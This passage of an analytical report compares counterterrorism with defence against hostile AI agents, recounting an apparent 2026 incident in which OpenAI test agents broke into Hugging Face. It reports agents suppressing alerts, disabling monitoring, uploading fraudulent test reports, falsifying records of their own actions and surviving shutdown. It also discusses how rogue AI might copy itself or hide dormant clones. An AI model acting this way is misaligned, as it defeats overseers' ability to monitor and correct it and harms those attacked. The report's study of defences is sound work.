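None of these totals is a count of confirmed break-ins. Companies that search their records more thoroughly will report more incidents, so the totals cannot show whose agents are most dangerous.

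### A stopped model, a shelved release and a lawsuit

OpenAI stopped work on the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack, then encrypted it and restricted access to it. It also began approving the restart of related work case by case. On 28 September it delayed the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour.

The problem continued despite these steps. On 6 October a model that OpenAI was using to check test results tried to upload fraudulent reports about those results. That month OpenAI also reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring.

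On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the public about safety. He asked a court to order the company to change its practices and give up the profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The complaint says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that this figure comes from OpenAI's own reports and is not a count of confirmed attacks. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI developer had found. No court has ruled on the claims.

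### Delay, defend, detect and disrupt

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy sorts defences against hostile agents into four layers:

| Layer | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Slow the spread of dangerous hacking abilities | Protecting model files from theft |
| Defend | Make targets harder to break into | Finding and fixing software flaws automatically |
| Detect | Discover agents that are attacking | Decoy systems |
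| Disrupt | Stop attacks and make them costlier | Cutting off computing power and money |

Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments to prioritise detection, because the other layers depend on it and even modest improvements could sharply reduce attackers' chances. The formula for exposing a plot shows the effect of such improvements if the steps of an intrusion replace the plot's members. If an intrusion takes 32 steps, as in the British test, and defenders notice each step independently with probability d, the chance that it goes unnoticed is (1 − d)³². The table uses invented values of d, and its last column assumes that agents attack 30 equally well-defended organisations at once.

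| Chance of noticing each step | Chance that one intrusion goes unnoticed | Chance that at least one of 30 does |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 19% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 65% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 2% |

Raising d from 1 to 10 per cent protects a single organisation well, but an attacker with 30 targets would still probably get into at least one unnoticed. The attacker loses much of the advantage of having many targets if the first organisation to notice warns the others. Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore propose a standard format for alerts about agents and an international exchange through which AI companies, cloud providers and governments would share them. In practice the steps are not independent, and noticing an attack helps only if somebody acts on it. For example, OpenAI's staff noticed the agents on 27 June but let the test continue.

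*Agent identifiers* are digital credentials that AI agents would present when connecting to critical infrastructure. Cryptography would make them hard to forge, and operators could use them to trace what each agent did. A hostile agent would not volunteer one, so identifiers would be most useful if operators refused or closely watched agents without them. They would help little against an agent that logs in with a stolen human account. Identifiers could also expose the people who use agents. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) warn in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* that the records needed to hold agents accountable may themselves amount to surveillance. Companies and governments have not yet agreed on a standard.

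*Honeypots* are decoy computers set up only to attract intruders and record what they do. Security teams have used them against human hackers for decades. Honeypots designed for AI agents could reveal how these agents behave, which defenders know very little about. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran an early one in 2024 and recorded millions of attacks, but only a handful seemed to come from AI agents. Honeypots also become less useful if agents learn to recognise them.

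*Customer checks* would require cloud and AI companies to verify who is renting their computers or using their models, as banks verify account holders. They could have made it harder for the hackers in the 2025 campaign to open accounts, although a government can use front companies to get around them. They would not stop agents that escape from their own developer's tests, or attackers who run freely downloadable models on their own machines. OpenAI already uses a version of these checks to give approved security teams fuller access to its models' hacking skills, and it approved Hugging Face after the attack. If it had done so earlier, Hugging Face might not have had to search for another model during the emergency.

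Of these proposals, AI software that sorts alerts has the best evidence behind it, because it exposed the intrusion at Hugging Face. That is one success, reported by the company that relied on the software. Agent identifiers and the alert exchange are still untested. CISA, the US federal agency best placed to help organise them, has also lost many of its staff.

### Plans for losing control

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which an expert panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote for governments, defines *loss of control* as when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The Hugging Face attack does not meet that definition, because OpenAI could switch off the agents on its own computers. California's complaint uses the term more loosely.

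*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes different responses to loss of control depending on its cause. If the loss is accidental, for example because automated systems interact too fast for people to supervise them, the paper recommends *circuit-breakers*, automatic cut-offs prepared in advance, like the halts that stop trading when share prices plunge. If an AI system deliberately works against human control, the paper recommends escalation, in which officials authorise steadily harsher measures and keep them in place until they have removed the threat.

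| Severity | Circuit-breakers for accidents | Escalation against a hostile system |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Automatic off-switches, isolated environments | Closer monitoring, isolating particular machines |
| Middle | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators | Shutting down networks and data centres |
| Highest | Shutdowns coordinated across several countries | Shutting down power and factories, despite catastrophic damage |

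The distinction may be hard to apply in the first hours of an incident. OpenAI's agents began to cooperate without anyone planning it, which looks like an accident, but they also tried to falsify records of their own actions. A circuit-breaker can stop a test before anyone has made the distinction. A rule that stopped any test after an alert like the one on 27 June would have given OpenAI time to investigate, though it would also have interrupted harmless tests.

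Gruetzemacher summarises several RAND Corporation studies of the same problem. Some set out how governments and companies should prepare and coordinate. One examines drastic ways to stop an AI system that has spread around the world, including shutting down the internet and disabling electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion. Another approach relies on physical limits that even a far more intelligent system could not get around, forcing it to use methods that often fail or attract attention, such as persuading people to help it.

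The measures at the top of Gruetzemacher's scale could kill many people by cutting off electricity, food and medicine. He therefore recommends stockpiles, backup power and off-switches that only people can operate, partly because officials would be more willing to order a shutdown that society could survive. The International AI Safety Report also recommends measures to build resilience, including stronger critical infrastructure, tools to detect AI-generated content and institutions able to respond to new threats. Stronger infrastructure and backup power would also help in storms and ordinary cyberattacks.

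Nobody has had to use these plans against an AI system that had escaped its developer. OpenAI's clean-up in July was a much easier test, and it still took more than a week. On 19 July agents from a different model regained control of an internal service using material earlier agents had left behind. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the Hugging Face attack, but on 29 July they found another version still running and shut it down.

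## What carries over from counterterrorism to defence against AI agents

The evidence on counterterrorism comes from campaigns against people, who take years to train and can be in only one place at a time. Some findings depend on these limits, and others would hold for any attacker. Police who arrest a bomb-maker have stopped him, but shutting down one version of an AI model may leave others running. OpenAI's staff had to search for other versions of the model that attacked Hugging Face, and they overlooked one on the company's own computers.

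### Removing attackers that can be copied

Arrests probably reduced suicide bombings in Israel because the groups could not quickly replace the people they lost. In the terror-stock model, the number of recruits each month does not depend on how many attackers are already active. With software, new attackers come from existing ones, so the number of new ones depends on how many survive.

Suppose that defenders remove a share q of the running copies in each round, and that every survivor then becomes m copies, counting itself. If there are N copies now, the next round begins with

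m × (1 − q) × N.

The population shrinks only when m(1 − q) is below 1, so defenders must remove a share greater than 1 − 1/m. That is more than half if survivors double in each round, and more than nine tenths if they multiply tenfold. Epidemiologists use the same threshold to calculate what share of people must be immune to stop a disease from spreading. The table starts with 1,000 copies and uses invented rates.

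| Growth of survivors per round | Share removed per round | m(1 − q) | Copies after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 40% | 1.2 | About 2,500 |
| Doubling | 60% | 0.8 | About 330 |
| Tenfold | 80% | 2 | 32,000 |
| Tenfold | 95% | 0.5 | About 30 |

How quickly defenders remove copies matters as much as what share they remove. If copies doubled every hour and defenders took a day to find and remove them, m would be 2²⁴, or almost 17 million, and no realistic removal rate would be enough. Growth would slow long before that, because each copy needs a computer powerful enough to run it. Making those computers harder to break into lowers m, and with it the share of copies that defenders have to remove. Cutting m from ten to five lowers that share from 90 to 80 per cent.

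Defenders also have to find every copy of a hostile AI system. Gruetzemacher warns that such a system could leave dormant clones on many devices and start again once people relaxed the emergency measures. The Islamic State also recovered from near-destruction, but that took years.

However, copies of an AI agent, unlike people, share the same flaws, so what defenders learn from one may help them find the rest. An agent also cannot copy its model without the *weights*, the file of numbers that training produces. Hackers who use Claude over the internet never receive that file, and Anthropic can cut them off. A system that has obtained its own weights is harder to stop. Vox expects that a rogue AI would quickly copy itself across every server it could reach, so stopping it might require shutting down large parts of the internet.

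### Chips and weights as scarce inputs

Removing uranium from research reactors reduces the risk of nuclear terrorism because a bomb needs a material that very few people can make. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to control advanced AI chips in much the same way.

The comparison works well for the large chip clusters that developers use to train leading models. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, note that such a cluster costs billions of dollars and gives off so much heat that it would be hard to put underground. They also think powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

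Model weights are harder to guard than uranium. A careful inventory can reveal that uranium is missing, but a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place. Ten groups could also each have all of the weights, whereas they would have to divide a stolen stock of uranium. Once a developer or a thief publishes weights, nobody can collect every copy. Publication helps defenders as well as attackers. Hugging Face, for example, used a freely downloadable model to analyse the intrusion into its systems.

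Small models weaken the comparison further. A bomb will always need several kilograms of fissile material, but the computing power needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model built with much less infrastructure than its American rivals used. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), cites R1 as evidence that new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data can matter as much as chips. Chip controls may therefore delay dangerous abilities for some years but not keep them scarce.

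Even an agent that has a copy of its own weights needs computers to run on. Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks, power, factories and robots as the things an AI system would need to survive on a global scale. Defenders could cut these off, but hospitals and waterworks need most of them too.

### Barriers like the cockpit door

Hardened cockpit doors were cheap and probably stopped nearly every hijacker who reached one. A cockpit has one entrance, and a hijacker who fails to get through it rarely gets a second attempt. Most software barriers lack both advantages. A company's network may have thousands of entrances, including every employee's account, and an agent that fails at one can try the next.

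A few software barriers are stronger than any physical door. A 128-bit encryption key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A trillion computers each testing a trillion keys a second would need about 11 million years to try them all, so guessing would be futile even for a far more intelligent agent. Gruetzemacher wants to use such limits, for example in hardware that makes an autonomous machine wait for cryptographic authorisation before it acts. An agent could still steal the key, deceive the person who holds it or exploit a mistake in the program that checks it.

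Barriers also fail when people leave them open. Cutting the misconfigured tests off from the internet would have been easy and almost enough on its own, but it depended on somebody checking the connection before every test. The Germanwings crash shows the opposite danger, that a strong lock can keep out people who need to get in. Hardware that refuses unauthorised commands could likewise lock out engineers in an emergency.

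Such barriers are attractive because, like the cockpit door, they work against attackers nobody has identified. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that if people could stop even a superintelligent system whenever it tried to do harm, it would matter much less whether the system had escaped, was serving a hostile government or was running on published weights. RAND researchers are optimistic that engineers can design such safeguards for critical infrastructure, but nobody can yet test them against an AI system more capable than the engineers.

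### Attackers that can try every target

The economists' account of transference assumes that attackers have limited people and money, so they must choose their targets. AI agents loosen those limits. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) starts from the fact that hackers prefer widely used software, because an attack takes so much work that it is profitable only if it reaches many victims. Suppose an attack costs $50,000 to develop and earns $10 per victim, so it breaks even at 5,000 victims. If an agent can develop it for $500, it breaks even at 50. A small clinic with unusual software would then lose the protection of obscurity.

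Transference may be weaker if attackers using AI agents can afford to attack everyone. An organisation that strengthens its defences would not send them to its neighbour, because they would already be attacking the neighbour. The economists' main objection to hardening, that it pushes harm onto others, would lose force. But agents cost money to run, so attackers will still favour profitable targets, and some harm will still shift to others.

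Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, asked how many defences an organisation would need against huge numbers of attacks. He works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. If each of n defences fails with probability p, and attackers make N independent attempts, the chance of at least one breach is

1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ.

This is the formula for layers of aviation security, extended to many attempts. Lohn's example uses weak defences that each fail 43 per cent of the time. Ten of them are enough to keep the chance of a breach in five attempts at about one in a thousand. The formula gives the following numbers for larger attacks.

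| Independent attempts | Defences needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10 |
| 1 million | 25 |
| 1 billion | 33 |
| 1 trillion | 41 |

Lohn concludes that a few more defences can make up for an enormous increase in attacks. That conclusion depends on the defences failing independently, and a stolen administrator's password may get an attacker past most of them at once. If one organisation in a thousand has a flaw like that, attackers who try 1,000 organisations have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one such organisation, however many defences the others have.

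Lohn also considered attackers that learn, so that a defence stays broken once an attacker has beaten it. Each attempt gives the defenders another chance to detect the attacker. With 15 defences that take about 20 attempts each to break, and a 5 per cent chance of detection per attempt, 100,000 separate attackers would have less than a 5 per cent chance of a single success. Doubling the number of defences to 30 makes a breach almost impossible, while the same formula with only ten makes one almost certain. Hospitals and small utilities can't afford many layers, so they may have too few to prevent a breach.

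The model also leaves out how one organisation's discovery of an attack can protect others. When the software's maker fixes the flaw, every customer who installs the fix is safer. This resembles the diffusion of benefits that criminologists found.

### Watching people to find agents

Searching a whole population for terrorists mostly flags innocent people, because plotters are rare. Break-ins by AI agents during tests are also rare. Anthropic at first found three in about 141,000 test runs. Monitoring software that caught all three but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the other runs would have raised about 1,400 false alarms.

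False alarms do less harm in defence against AI agents than in counterterrorism. An engineer can pause a test run and read its records without harming anyone, whereas Rahinah Ibrahim was handcuffed because of a mistaken entry on the no-fly list. Developers can also read the messages that agents send each other, so cooperating agents, like the members of a large plot, are easier to expose than agents acting alone, provided that staff understand what they are reading.

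The privacy problem also arises when agents work for members of the public. An agent that reads somebody's email and books their travel creates a record of that person's life. Customer checks and agent identifiers would connect the record to a name, and a false alarm could lead to an innocent person losing their account or being visited by the police.

Governments have also tended to use counterterrorism powers for other purposes, as the FBI's searches for information about political donors and the strikes on drug boats show. A register of who runs which agents would interest immigration officers and tax inspectors as well as people hunting for hostile software. A shortage of staff has limited such uses, but AI software could read everyone's records at little cost.

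Leaving the records with companies, as Congress did with phone records in 2015, would avoid a central database but would not by itself stop a government from collecting a great deal of data. Data is therefore safest when nobody collects it, which is a reason to concentrate monitoring on developers' own tests and on the networks that agents attack.

### Sabotage between states

The invasion of Iraq showed that a government can go to war on confident intelligence that is wrong. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect governments to face similar decisions about *superintelligence*, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They think a country that alone had it could dominate the others, so rivals would sabotage its project first, and that each country would hold back because it knew this. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear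 doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Sabotage would escalate, perhaps from covert interference in a model's training to open cyberattacks and then to strikes on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents, including American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. It adds that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can sabotage it.

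Arnold's article in AI Frontiers disputes the first condition. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence, or they might miss a new algorithm that needed few chips. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that favours halting advanced AI development, adds that there is no clear threshold to watch for. A model trained to write better software also becomes better at AI research, and progress comes in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack.

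Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that intelligence would raise the alarm 80 per cent of the time if it were and 20 per cent of the time if it were not. The chance that an alarm is correct is

(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 17 per cent.

Even if the rival never came close, there would be a 67 per cent chance of at least one false alarm within five years.

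Sabotage may also fail. MIRI points out that developers can restart training from a saved version, and that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without nuclear weapons. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) also objects that the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone, because a country that stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, adds that a victim might not know whom to blame. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over a race, but warns that if AI projects became well protected against covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain.

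Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself, so rejecting MAIM would not remove them. They think the development to watch for is fully automated AI research by a large fleet of AI systems, which they expect to take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also think deterrence can work without precise lines. For example, no rival has taken down the American power grid, even though American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response. They want inspections and other checks to eventually replace spying.

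Proponents of sabotaging rival AI projects have compared it to American preemption of Iran's nuclear work. That comparison now helps their case less, because inspectors lost track of much of Iran's enriched uranium after the bombing. Sabotaged AI developers would have the same reason to hide their work, and model weights are much easier to hide than uranium. Countries could avoid this problem by agreeing to inspections before any attack, but they would have to do so while still competing.

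Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would keep up with the other's progress and protect its data centres and the rest of society so that no sudden attack could succeed. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also prefer resilience to winning the race or restricting it. Supporters of MAIM instead want data centres to stay vulnerable, because they fear that a rival would see heavy fortification as preparation for a bid to dominate. Much of the disagreement is about how quickly one country could pull ahead. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly over many steps, which gives a resilient country time to adapt. If one country could pull far ahead within months, resilience would protect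 its rival much less.

An attack by agents that no government sent would be harder still to judge. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior American officials during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players needed to know who or what was responsible before they could choose a response. Transluce had the same difficulty in a real case, when it could not confidently say whose agents had probed Canada's national library.

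### Autonomous or limited defenders

Some people argue that only autonomous AI agents will be fast enough to stop other agents. Lohn's work gives this some support. If defenders detect intruders at a rate of λ per hour, and an intruder needs τ hours to get past each of n defences, its chance of getting through unnoticed is e^(−λτn). With ten defences and λτ equal to 1, that chance is 0.005 per cent. If attackers become ten times faster and detection does not, the chance rises to 37 per cent.

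This is a good argument for automatic detection but a weaker one for defenders that pursue attackers on their own initiative. Defenders can also make τ longer, and Lohn suggests doing so by requiring a person to approve risky actions, limiting how fast data can leave a network, and locking accounts after failed attempts. Attackers often move slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms. At Hugging Face, software sorted the alerts and reconstructed the attack, while people decided what to do.

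Autonomous pursuers would need the same skills as attackers, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of those skills. The law in most countries also forbids defenders to break into somebody else's computer, even to remove an intruder. A pursuer that ignored this limit could damage innocent people's systems, just as the missile in Kabul killed a family while the military was looking for a bomber.

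In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors proposed a more limited kind of system called Scientist AI. It would try to explain the world and answer questions with probabilities, but would have no goals of its own and take no actions. It could be used to estimate how likely an agent's next step is to cause harm, and to block the step if the risk is above a limit that people have set. But somebody could turn such a system into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. And it could supervise only agents whose operators agreed to connect them to it, so it would be more useful against accidents than against hostile states.

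Limited tools may not be enough against an AI system that has already spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers specialised AI built to counter such a system, an internet shutdown and a nuclear electromagnetic pulse. Vermeer found none of them reliable, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025). The rogue system might turn the defending AI to its own use, and the internet has so many cables and alternative routes that a shutdown might be practically impossible, as 112.ua's *How to kill a rogue AI* notes. Nobody has compared autonomous and limited defenders in a realistic test.

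### The case against the comparison

One objection to the comparison is that most known AI incidents resemble industrial accidents more than terrorism. Terrorists choose victims to frighten an audience, while OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on a test. The evidence on backlash and deterrence concerns people who get angry or afraid, and nobody knows whether anything similar applies to software. Developers can also test agents, retrain them and decline to release them, which is a kind of control governments have never had over terrorists. On this view, aircraft certification and independent accident investigation are better precedents, and talk of terrorism mainly encourages governments to claim emergency powers.

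This objection is strong for accidents in tests but weaker for campaigns that human hackers direct, like the one in September 2025. Those hackers could in principle be deterred or arrested, and they could move to other targets or to another developer's model.

Another objection is that the comparison understates the danger. Terrorist attacks are frequent enough to study, and countries recover from them. If people permanently lost control of a powerful AI system, there would be no second incident to learn from. This possibility makes break-even analysis much less useful, but it does not justify any particular measure, since people made the same kind of argument about Iraq's supposed weapons.

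The comparison is least doubtful for the defenders, who are still people working in organisations. The FBI in August 2001 and OpenAI in June 2026 both had a warning and did not treat it as urgent.
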